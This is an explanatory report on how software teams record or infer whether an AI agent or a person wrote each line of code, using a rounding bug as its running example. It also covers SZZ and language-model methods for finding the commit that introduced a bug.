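      "context": ["AGENTS.md", "src/cart.ts"],
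      "human_edits": "none",
      "checks": ["unit tests passed", "AI review approved"],
      "merged_by": "developer-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The request contains no rounding rule and the context lists no accounting document, which points to the manager's omission. The review and merge happen after the commit, so the shop would have to complete the record then.

To look up a line, an investigator runs `git blame`, opens the trace for the commit it returns and finds the range that contains the line. For the rounding bug, this again leads to the clean-up agent. The content hash, a short value computed from the text of a range, is meant to deal with moved code. Identical text has the same hash wherever it appears, so the investigator can hash the moved lines and search older records for a match. The search fails if the clean-up agent re-indented any of the lines, or if the investigator hashes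 four lines where the original range had five.

The standard doesn't require a record to include a commit identifier, conversation link, contributor type or hash, although the lookup can't work without the commit identifier. It also lets each tool decide where to store records and what to do when someone rewrites the history. In April 2026 Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated the standard as something to assess and reported early interest. In late November 2026 Cursor's text of the standard was still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Its schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so its own sample records, marked 0.1.0, would fail validation.

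### Checkpoints and notes in Git AI

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, has its own format and does handle storage and rewritten history. It relies on hooks, which are programs that a coding tool runs automatically at set moments. According to the version 1.0 release announcement, a hook takes a checkpoint just before an agent edits a file and credits any change since the previous checkpoint to the human. After the edit, a second checkpoint credits the new changes to the agent.

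At each commit, Git AI condenses the checkpoints into an authorship log, which lists the lines that each agent session wrote, along with the agent, the model and a pointer to the full session. It attaches the log as a Git note, which is text that Git stores alongside a commit without changing the commit itself. The entry for the rounding bug would be the file's path followed by `session_1 18-21`. Since May 2026, the log has also linked each line to the exact tool call that produced it, according to Git AI's *Sessions v2 and Cursor background agents* (2026).

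Developers often rewrite history before they merge. A rebase replays a branch's commits on top of newer code, and a squash combines several commits into one. Both create commits with new identifiers, and the notes stay attached to the old commits. Git can copy notes to the new commits, but Git's *notes.adoc* states that someone must first configure which notes to copy. Git AI instead rebuilds the logs. After a rebase, it takes the attributions from the tip of the old branch, goes through the new commits in order and matches each commit's lines to their earlier authors. After a squash, it merges the logs of the combined commits.

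Its `git-ai blame` command runs ordinary `git blame`, then looks up each line in the log of the commit that `git blame` returns. By default, the rounding lines would therefore probably appear under the clean-up agent's session. According to Git AI's *git-ai* page, the command accepts all the standard options, so `git-ai blame -C` should trace the moved lines back to the coding agent.

OpenAI now owns Git AI. It hired the founders to help prove the return on investment of its coding agent, Codex, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026). A company comparing Codex with a competitor's agent may therefore be relying on a measuring tool owned by one of the vendors.

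### Session transcripts

A transcript contains the whole session: the prompts, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, their output and any reasoning the tool displays. It can show that the agent searched for a rounding rule and found none, or that it never looked. It also preserves mistakes that the agent made and corrected before the commit, which matter for computing escape rates. con/serve's *Git AI* page, written for research software projects, suggests keeping line-level records for attribution and transcripts for the reasoning behind the code. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a single format that combines the two.

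Git AI also offers an `/ask` command for talking to "the agent that wrote the code". In practice, a model reads the stored transcript and answers from it. Its answer is an interpretation, so an investigator should check it against the transcript.

| Question about the rounding bug | Trailer | Line-level record | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the commit? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
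| Who wrote the rounding line? | No | Yes | Yes, after some searching |
| Did the request state a rounding rule? | No | Only through a link to the session | Yes, if the developer passed on the manager's words |
| Did the agent read the accounting rules? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the developer read the code before merging? | No | No | No |

### How records fail

Git AI calls detecting AI code an "anti-pattern" and relies on agents to report what they wrote, so its record is only as accurate as their reports. Each of the following gaps in reporting makes AI work look human. Git AI's *Changelog* describes how Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor each changed the way they named or delivered edits, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked". Git AI's *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* (2026) reports a fix for lines between AI edits that had been credited to humans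 by default. Text that a developer pastes from a chatbot in a browser is also credited to the developer at the next checkpoint, because no hook runs in the browser.

Other failures credit AI with human work. In April 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits by default. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that the line appeared even on commits by developers who had not used Copilot and had turned off its chat features. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, but the false lines remain in any commit history that nobody has rewritten. Git AI could also over-credit AI after a rebase, because it matches lines to their original AI author even if someone altered them while resolving a conflict. A mistake that person makes may therefore be recorded as the agent's.

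No single label shows who did what in a line that one contributor wrote and another edited. According to Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*, the tool attributes such a line to whoever edited it last, whether the developer or the AI. If the developer had renamed a variable in the rounding line before committing, Git AI would have attributed the line to the developer, although the agent chose the rounding. Agent Trace's `mixed` label avoids this error, but only the successive versions of the line can show who chose the rounding.

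Records can also be lost. When someone presses "Squash and merge" on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the new commit on its own servers, where Git AI's hooks don't run, so the team needs an extra automated step to rebuild the log. Cloning a repository copies the commits but not the notes. Each user has to add a setting to get them, so *Problem*, a message to Git's mailing list, proposed that Git fetch notes by default. In very busy repositories, with about a thousand commits an hour, Git AI found that some users' notes never reached the server.

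`git-ai blame` overlays AI names on Git's ordinary output, so where there is no log, the reader sees the name of the person who committed the code and can mistake the missing log for evidence that this person wrote it. A team that counts bugs by origin should record human work explicitly and count every line without a record as unknown.

Finally, someone can falsify a record or leave it out. Anyone can type or delete a trailer, and anyone with permission to push notes can replace them. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft format for signed statements about commits, records the author, the model, the agent's instructions and any human approval. A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but if a hook missed an edit, the signed statement will still contain the wrong label.

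### What recording costs

Line ranges take up almost no space, but transcripts can be large. A small tool called whogitit stores the text of prompts in the Git note itself, as its *Data Formats* shows. Its code warns at 512 KB per note and rejects anything above 4 MB. Git AI keeps sessions outside Git, partly to save space and partly because they can contain passwords or personal data, which would otherwise spread to every copy of the notes.

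The records also show how people work. Git AI's paid service lets team leads see usage patterns and live activity, and Git AI advertises it as a way to identify who uses background agents effectively. Developers have reason to care how others read AI labels. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* took its headline from the reaction to the false Copilot trailers. If managers use the records to rank staff, people who fear the AI label can paste AI-written code from a browser instead, which makes the records less reliable.

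Git AI makes raw transcripts readable only by the person who created them. This protects developers, but an investigator then needs the cooperation of someone whose work is under suspicion. A reasonable compromise is to keep line-level records for as long as the code exists and transcripts for a fixed period, and to open a transcript only to investigate a specific error, with a second person present. The period should depend on how long errors take to surface. Thirty days would have been enough for the rounding bug, which surfaced after three weeks, but not for a fault that appears only in the annual accounts.

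### Documents and other workflows

Word processors such as Google Docs and Microsoft Word keep version histories that show which account changed a shared document and when. Suppose an accountant pastes in a chatbot's paragraph that gives the fall in takings as 3%, and later changes the figure to 5%. The history records both versions under the accountant's name. This is the right attribution if the 5% is wrong, but if the 3% was wrong and nobody changed it, the history would still attribute the error to the accountant, with no record of the chatbot.

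In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for such histories. Its three basic elements are entities, such as a document or a file; activities, which use and generate entities; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. A PROV record of the report would treat the two versions as separate entities. It would link the first version to a drafting activity (`wasGeneratedBy`), and that activity to the chatbot (`wasAssociatedWith`). It would link the second version to the first (`wasDerivedFrom`) through an editing activity associated with the accountant.

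PROV can also record that one agent `actedOnBehalfOf` another. The shop can use this relation to show that the coding agent worked for the developer, without naming the developer as the author of the rounding line. This keeps authorship separate from accountability, which a single "author" field can't do.

But PROV is only a vocabulary, and a person or tool still has to write the statements at every handover. PROV also allows records to be incomplete. If a record has no statement that the coding session `used` the accounting rules, the agent may have ignored them, or the logging tool may have failed to record that the agent opened the file.

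### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The article sets minimum contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

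These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

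Article 12 would not settle who wrote the rounding line, because an agent that writes discount code for a shop would not normally count as high-risk. The article does apply to a system that ranks job applicants, which has to log events relevant to risk and monitoring, but it does not expressly require the log to separate the system's ranking from a recruiter's later changes. An employer that wants to know whether the software or the recruiter wrongly rejected someone should save the original ranking and log each change to it.

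## Inferring authorship when no record was kept

Most projects don't record whether a person or AI wrote each line of code, so an investigator often has to work it out afterwards. The investigator can look for traces that AI tools leave in the repository, such as a bot's name on a commit. These traces are fairly good evidence, but much AI work leaves none. The investigator can also run a classifier, a program trained to tell AI work from human work by its style. A classifier can assess any change, but it is often wrong.

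### Traces in the repository

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI coding tools. They sorted the signs into four types and checked samples totaling 495 items by hand. The precision figures below are the share of matches that were genuine.

| Trace | Example | Precision, October 2025 data | Precision, April 2026 data |
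|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Claude's own account as the commit's author | 100% | 100% |
| Signature in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on a developer's name | `(aider)` | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file only | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules` | not checked | 92.0% |

Each figure is based on 38 to 95 items, so the differences between the two dates may not mean much. Part of the rise for message signatures comes from a corrected search pattern for one tool, Replit. Some of the false matches on names came from people called Claude.

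The checkers judged commits from their messages and the project's address, so their labels show whether a trace is genuine but don't establish who wrote the code. They judged that 139 of the 146 genuine message signatures were on commits produced entirely by an agent, and that seven were on commits a person had written with an agent's help. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI involvement in security fixes, treats each trace as a declaration that an agent took part, not as verified authorship. A configuration file is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone set the tool up. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's account or signature.

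Missing traces are a bigger problem than false ones. In the October 2025 data, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 28,154 (3.3%) had Claude's bot account as the author, and they had to search for message signatures to find the rest. Which traces are missing varies by tool. In data from December 2024, Cursor had configuration files in 28,909 projects but no traces in commits. Aider, an open-source coding tool, had only four configuration files, but 25,215 commits by 355 developers carried its suffix.

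All the searches combined give only a minimum count, since nobody knows how many Claude Code commits carry no trace. Disclosure depends largely on settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that users can replace Claude Code's attribution with any text and turn off Cursor's trailer. The search rules also need constant updating. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found identifiable traces from 29 tools, and Khosravani and Mockus found no Claude configuration files in the December 2024 data.

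### Commits and pull requests show different agents

An investigator who searches only commits or only pull requests can miss most of a coding agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus compared the agent commits they had identified with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 of those pull requests but only 843 identifiable commits. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. In a matched period, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories where commits showed that Claude Code had been used. The search of commits found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had found Codex.

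Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex works in the cloud and submits pull requests, and squash merges then erase its name from the commits. Claude Code tends to commit directly. Part of the gap may also come from AIDev's rules. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so AIDev can recognise its pull requests only by their trailers.

The kind of work also differs between pull requests and commits, even for the same tool. Devin, a coding agent, appears often in both. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A study that counts AI errors from only one source therefore samples particular tools doing particular jobs, and this includes Khosravani and Mockus's own comparison of defects in AI and human commits.

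For the rounding bug, an investigator should check both the commit and its pull request for all four types of trace. If there is no trace, the investigator has learned very little.

### Classifiers for pull requests

People already judge authorship by style, without software. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed that comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, and nothing in the repository shows who was right.

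Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, built a classifier for such cases from AIDev data: 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 that the dataset labels as human. The method has four steps:

1. It deletes everything that names the tool, including trailers, links, standard templates and mentions in ordinary sentences.
2. It converts the title and description, the commit messages and the added code into lists of numbers, using existing language models. It adds 41 measurements, such as the number of commits and the length of the description.
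3. A small neural network learns to place pull requests by the same kind of author close together.
4. A new pull request gets the label of the group whose centre is nearest.

On a sample split evenly between AI and human changes, where guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5, the classifier reached 0.89. It reached 0.85 with the title and description alone and 0.65 with the code alone, so almost all of the signal is in how the author describes the change.

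The agents have recognisable habits. Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan" 97% of the time. Codex's commit messages have a median length of 35 characters, while Claude Code's have a median of 231, not counting the trailer.

The classifier may have learned to recognise repositories instead of authors, because AIDev's human pull requests came from more popular projects than its AI ones. Ghaleb tested this in two ways. With AI pull requests from similarly popular projects, the score was 0.86. Within the 810 repositories that had both human and AI pull requests, a version that used only titles and descriptions scored 0.81 on repositories left out of training. Some of the original score therefore came from recognising repositories, but most of it remained in both tests.

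The classifier's reliance on descriptions is a serious weakness for tracing errors, because it largely detects who wrote the description, and the error is in the code. It could attribute handwritten code to an agent because the developer asked an AI system for the commit message, or attribute AI code to a human because the person who pasted it in typed "fix discount". A developer can also evade the classifier easily by telling the agent to write in a plain, human-like style.

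Ghaleb also found that 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests (5.0%) contained explicit signs of AI use, such as a trailer naming the tool. Among the 87 that the classifier rated at least 90% likely to be AI, 39.1% had such signs, although the classifier was never given them. This is good evidence that the classifier detects something real. At least one in twenty of the dataset's human labels is therefore doubtful, and errors in authorship labels carry over into any error rates computed from them.

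### Single commits without signatures

A pull request can mix commits by a person and an agent, so a label for the whole request doesn't show who wrote each commit. Horikawa and colleagues therefore studied individual commits, using 7,837,946 from 1,226 repositories. They used signatures to label commits from five agents, then hid the signatures from the detectors. They tested each detector on repositories that were not in its training data.

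The main performance measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best detectors on the full test set reached 0.859. One of them used only the commit messages, while a detector of the same type that used only the code reached 0.716.

Message length explains much of this. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. With the code alone it was 0.533, close to chance. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a stronger general-purpose model, did not solve the problem. Given 16 labelled examples, it reached 0.802 on a smaller sample, about the same as the purpose-built detectors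 without a pretrained language model.

The detectors also cope badly with change:

- **New agents.** When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector's AUC for it was 0.524. A detector that used measured features such as message length did better, at 0.702, but at its chosen threshold it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.
- **New habits.** A detector trained on June 2025 commits had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a fall in the number of Copilot commits that carried its usual templates.
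- **Changing people.** Human commit messages have also been getting longer, which makes them harder to tell from an agent's.

### Locating AI-written lines

A classifier that reads the code itself could in principle point to the faulty line. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tried this with two versions of one code-writing model, the first adjusted on AI-written files and the second on human-written ones. Both read a file token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and estimate how likely each token is given everything before it. The score for token *x*ₜ is

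*s*ₜ = log *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens, AI version) − log *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens, human version)

If the AI version gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the human version gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, which counts towards AI authorship. Subtracting the human version's log probability corrects for tokens, such as a closing bracket, that are easy to predict whoever wrote them. The average score determines how the file is classified. Additional small networks use signals from the models to classify single lines and blocks of 8 or 16 lines.

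The method works well on whole files and poorly on short insertions. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human files, the averaged score detected 79% of files that a model had written from a specification, 12% of those where a model had continued a person's code, and 6% of those where a model had filled gaps in the middle. Judging 8-line blocks instead raised the last two figures to 26% and 11%. The rounding code is a difficult case because it is only four lines in a larger file.

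Xu and colleagues also measured false alarms on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as entirely human-written. Their four methods of classifying whole files wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. The rate was much higher for smaller units, at about 9% of 16-line blocks, 10% of 8-line blocks and 17.33% of lines. In a 400-line file written entirely by a person, the tool would on average highlight about 69 lines as AI-written. The faulty line could easily be one of them, which would wrongly support an investigator's existing suspicion of an agent.

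False alarms also vary by programming language. The version based on 16-line blocks flagged 0.55% of files overall, but 2.21% of C files and 4.31% of Dart files. The Dart figure is uncertain because it comes from only 11 flagged files out of 255. The averaged token score flagged no Dart files and did worst on Objective-C, at 1.88%. A team would need to measure false alarms for its own language and tool. A single threshold for everyone would expose some programmers to false suspicion several times as often as others because of the language they use.

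### The probability that a flagged change is AI-written

Even a good detector can be weak evidence about a single change, because the answer depends on how common AI-written changes are to begin with. Two properties describe the detector. Sensitivity is the share of AI work that it correctly labels AI, and specificity is the share of human work that it correctly labels human. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all changes that AI wrote, then

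P(AI-written | flagged) = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a balanced sample, its F1 score would be 0.90, slightly better than AgenTag's. The table applies this detector to 1,000 changes at two base rates. The lower rate, 5.9%, is the share of agent commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test data. The higher rate, 80%, is close to what Anthropic reported for its merged code in May 2026.

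| | Base rate 5.9% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | 59 | 800 |
| AI-written and flagged | 53 | 720 |
| Human-written and flagged | 94 | 20 |
| Probability that a flagged change is AI-written | 36% | 97% |
| Probability that an unflagged change is AI-written | 0.7% | 31% |

At the lower base rate, almost two thirds of the flagged changes are human work, because human changes are so common that the detector produces more false flags than correct ones even though it wrongly flags only one in ten of them. At the higher base rate, a flag is nearly always right, though answering "AI" every time would be right 80% of the time. A "human" verdict is less reliable at that rate, since AI wrote almost a third of the changes that the detector does not flag.

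Real detectors show the same pattern. The best precision that Horikawa and colleagues found on their full test set was 33.2%. That detector caught about half of the agent commits and flagged about 6% of the "human" ones, a rate calculated here from the published figures. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the data counts a commit as "human" if it has no recognised sign of AI.

The right base rate for an investigation is usually specific to the case rather than the average for a whole dataset. At the shop, it would depend on how often this developer uses an agent for this kind of work. An investigator who doesn't know that can't calculate the probability that a flagged change is AI-written.

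### Which uses are defensible

Classifiers are best suited to estimating how much of a large body of work AI wrote, because errors that are hopeless for a single change can be corrected in the total. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, did this for Python functions on GitHub. Their correction is

AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

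In the example with the lower base rate, the detector flags 14.7% of changes. The formula gives (0.147 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5.9%, which is the true share even though most of the detector's flags are wrong.

Daniotti and colleagues used this method to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US contributors in December 2024. That figure is now mainly of historical interest.

The correction works only if the error rates measured in testing still hold. If the false alarm rate in the example were really 12% instead of 10%, the formula would return 8.3%, about 40% too high. Daniotti and colleagues measured their error rates partly on functions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those rates may not apply to current agents. For a reliable estimate, an organisation should regularly test the detector on its own recent work whose authorship it knows.

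Screening is also reasonable, as long as a person follows up each flag. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, agents made 31.6% of the highest-scoring 1% of commits, about five times their share in a random sample. That top 1% contained only 5% of all the agent work, so screening can find examples but can't show that the rest is human. Researchers can use it to look for mislabelled items in a "human" dataset, as Ghaleb did. A team can use it to choose which commits to examine or to decide whose session transcripts to ask for before someone deletes them.

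Nobody should use a classifier to blame one author for one error. Base rates are one problem. Another is that a change containing a bug is probably larger than average, and size is one of the things that makes a human commit look like an agent's. The detector's false alarm rate for faulty human work could therefore be higher than the published figure, and none of these studies measured it separately. The developer who merged the rounding bug would have no good way to answer such an accusation, because the evidence would largely be the length of a commit message. If a classifier flags that commit, the investigator should ask the developer how they made the change and look for the agent's session files.

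## Tracing a software bug to the change that introduced it

Knowing who wrote a commit is only useful once an investigator has found the commit that introduced the bug. Researchers usually look for that commit with SZZ, a family of methods named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published the original in 2005. SZZ works backwards from the repair, on the assumption that the lines a developer changed to fix a bug are the lines that caused it.

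### How SZZ works

The original method has four steps:

1. Find the fix, for example by looking for the bug report's number in commit messages.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on those lines as they stood just before the fix, to get the commit that last touched each one.
4. Discard any commit made after someone reported the bug, since it came too late to have caused it.

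SZZ reports all the remaining commits as bug-introducing. Suppose a developer at the shop repairs the rounding bug like this:

```diff
 function discountedTotal(items) {
-  const prices = items.map(i => roundToCent(i.price * 0.9));
-  return sum(prices);
+  const prices = items.map(i => i.price * 0.9);
+  return roundToCent(sum(prices));
 }
```

The fix deletes two lines, and `git blame` returns the clean-up agent's commit for both. The date filter doesn't remove that commit, because the clean-up happened before the accountant noticed the missing cents. Plain SZZ therefore attributes the bug to an agent that only moved the code, unless the third step uses Git's `-C` option.

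### The main variants

Later researchers kept this approach but changed which lines it traces or which candidates it keeps. *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) describes the main variants.

| Variant | What it changes | Result for the rounding bug |
|---|---|---|
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting changes | Clean-up agent, because moving code to another file is not a formatting change |
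| MA-SZZ | Also skips commits that change no code, such as merges | Clean-up agent |
| RA-SZZ | Also skips refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does | Perhaps the coding agent if the code were in Java, but the shop uses TypeScript, which the refactoring detectors can't read |
| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent candidate | Clean-up agent, the only candidate |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the candidate that changed the most lines | Clean-up agent, the only candidate |

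Rosa and colleagues tested the variants on 1,258 fixes whose commit messages named the commit that introduced the bug. Basic SZZ found 68% of the named commits (its recall), but only 39% of the commits it reported were correct (its precision). R-SZZ had a recall of 57% and a precision of 66%. The date filter helped only a little, raising R-SZZ's precision from 63% to 66% on the 119 fixes with a real bug report date.

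Overall scores like these don't show which kinds of history a tool can handle. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial Git histories with known answers. PyDriller, a widely used tool, solved 161. A rule that always picks the second commit in the history solved 160, but only 97 of those were histories that PyDriller also solved. Artificial histories reveal what makes a tool fail, though not how accurate it is on real projects.

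Some seemingly obvious improvements introduce new failures. SZZ Unleashed solved 156 histories when it blamed only the deleted lines, but only 28 when it followed each line two steps further back, because it then returned wrong commits along with the right ones. Tracing single tokens instead of whole lines solved 31 histories that line-level tracing had not, but failed on 23 that line-level tracing had solved. For example, one fix changes `return locked;` to `return !locked;`. This adds a token but deletes none, so token-level tracing has nothing to blame.

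### Bugs that SZZ cannot trace

The same problem affects whole lines. If the coding agent had forgotten to exclude gift cards from the discount, the fix might be a new `if` statement, and a new line has no history. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, found that 17.47% of bug fixes could not be traced for this kind of reason and called them "ghost commits". In SZZBench, none of the nine configurations solved any of the 17 histories in which the bug was an omission or a deletion. Some researchers instead blame the lines around the addition, or unchanged lines that use the same variables, but both methods are guesses about which old line should have been different.

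SZZ also fails when the cause is in a file that the fix doesn't touch. A developer might rename a function and forget to update one of the places that call it. The fix corrects the call, but the call's history doesn't include the renaming. In an analysis of failed traces, *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* found that 37.9% of the bug-introducing commits were outside the history of the files that the fix had changed. The result also depends on how the developer repairs the bug. If the shop had corrected the total in the checkout code and left the discount function alone, SZZ would have traced the bug to whoever last edited the checkout code.

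Tangled commits, which mix a fix with unrelated changes, lead SZZ to flag earlier commits that did not cause the bug. If the developer who repaired the rounding also deleted an old logging line, SZZ would report the author of that line too. Rosa and colleagues found a fix that added two lines and deleted two. Only the added lines were related to the bug, but SZZ traced the deleted ones.

Some bugs have no introducing commit. *How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, calls a bug intrinsic if a change to the project's own code introduced it, and extrinsic if it came from a change outside the code's history, such as a new requirement or an update to an external service. In one example, the search engine ElasticSearch had code that downloaded plugins from GitHub. About seven months after developers wrote it, GitHub changed its programming interface and the downloads stopped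 working. The fix changed the original lines, so SZZ would trace the bug to the people who wrote them, even though the lines were correct at the time.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues separate the two kinds by imagining a "perfect test" that can run on every past version of the software and applies the requirements in force when that version was current. The bug first appeared in the earliest version in the unbroken run of failures before the fix. It is intrinsic if the code added in that version made the test fail, and extrinsic if the test failed because a requirement or a dependency had changed. They could not run such tests, so they worked through them mentally, using bug reports, code reviews and the code history.

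They examined 116 bugs in ElasticSearch and in Nova, a part of the cloud platform OpenStack:

| | Nova | ElasticSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, introducing commit found | 34 | 38 |
| Intrinsic, introducing commit not found | 4 | 7 |
| Extrinsic | 12 (21%) | 5 (9%) |
| Unclear | 7 | 9 |

Even careful manual work found an introducing commit for only 72 of the 116 bugs (62%). A tally of human and AI errors needs separate categories for extrinsic and unclear bugs, because a method that always returns a commit will attribute these bugs to a human or an AI.

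The rounding bug would be extrinsic if the accounts had rounded item by item when the agent wrote its code and the finance team had changed the rule a week later.

### Methods that use language models

The methods of 2025 and 2026 use language models to work out what the bug was before deciding where it came from. *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model summarise the cause of the bug from the fix and its commit message, and discard files unrelated to the bug. It then tests the model's understanding of the bug by checking whether it can tell the faulty version of the code from the repaired one. If it can, the model picks the introducing commit from a list of candidates. If not, the model only ranks the suspicious lines, and the method traces the top-ranked ones in the usual way. This raised F1 by 6.9% to 16.0% over earlier methods on three datasets. But the candidates still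 come from `git blame`, so the right commit may not be among them.

An agent can search more widely. In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a model five Git tools and up to 15 turns. They recommend that it start with `git blame`, but it can also search the whole repository for a name or follow a function's history. If the blamed commit only reorganised code, they tell it to run blame again from the version before that commit, which is what the rounding bug requires. When several candidate commits remain, the agent applies the but-for test by checking whether the bug would exist without each one.

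AgentSZZ found 64% of the introducing commits for Linux fixes that only add lines, compared with 40% for LLM4SZZ. It found 43% when the cause was outside the history of the fixed files, compared with 16% for LLM4SZZ. However, its confidence ratings are of little use, since it gave 40 of the 50 wrong answers that Lyu and colleagues examined with high confidence. In 24 of the 50, it chose a plausible commit near the right one without tracing back to the earliest cause.

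An agent can work well with even less guidance. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) first built an agent that started from SZZ's candidates and then ran a binary search through older versions of the files, but they found that they could remove both stages. Their simpler agent gets every commit that touched the fixed files, along with ordinary search tools. It searches for short strings from the fix or its message (median length 21 characters) and reads the matching commits. For a fix that only added a safety check around a function, the agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had introduced it.

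On a sample of 200 Linux fixes, basic SZZ had an F1 of 0.54, LLM4SZZ 0.64 and the simple agent 0.81. Little of the agent's gain came from using a better model, since LLM4SZZ reached only 0.65 with the agent's model. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain either, because the agent scored 0.82 on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended. The agent failed on 13 of those 100 fixes. In four of the failures, the commit that introduced the bug had not touched any of the files the fix changed, so the agent never saw it.

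### Claude Code without instructions

*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction too. The researchers gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 5 model, a repository, the fix and a short request to find the commit or commits that introduced the bug. They didn't tell it how to search or give it a list of candidates.

Kondo and colleagues tested on 79 Java fixes from 70 repositories, taken from Rosa and colleagues' data. In each fix's message, the developer had named the commit that introduced the bug, so a method could read the answer there. Earlier studies had hidden the commit's identifier, but Kondo and colleagues found that 32 of the 79 messages contained other clues, such as a description of the faulty change, its author or its date. They removed these as well, cut off all history after the fix and blocked internet access. They ran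 each method that uses a language model three times per fix, with the same model for every method.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, all 79 cases | F1, 67 corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 | not reported |
| L-SZZ | 0.478 | 0.418 | 0.446 | not reported |
| R-SZZ | 0.536 | 0.468 | 0.500 | not reported |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.622 | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.728 |
| Risse and Böhme's first agent | 0.655 | 0.616 | 0.635 | 0.758 |
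| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.685 | 0.806 |
| Risse and Böhme's simple agent | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.826 |
| Claude Code | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.938 |

AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ, which were meant to improve on basic SZZ, all scored below it. SZZ depends on `git blame`, but Claude Code used it for only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands. In 79.7% of runs, it first looked through lists of commits and then opened the promising ones. Without any commit messages, it needed a third more tool calls, but its F1 fell only to 0.751, a difference that was not statistically significant.

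In 22 of the 79 cases, at least one run disagreed with the reference answer. Kondo and colleagues examined all 22 by hand:

- **Claude Code was wrong in 6.** In four of these, it chose a related commit, such as an earlier, incomplete fix.
- **The reference answer was wrong in 7.** In one, the bug was in Android code, but the commit that the developer had named affected only iOS code. The commit just before it was the real cause.
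- **The reference was ambiguous or incomplete in 9.** Four of these turned on whether a bug begins when someone writes the faulty code or when a later change triggers it. Two were disagreements about whether something was a bug at all, two involved identical commits on different branches, and in one the fix had repaired two bugs but the reference covered only one.

The developers who fixed these bugs therefore named the wrong commit in at least 7 of 79 cases (9%). The true number could be higher, because Kondo and colleagues did not search for other causes in the cases where Claude Code and the reference agreed.

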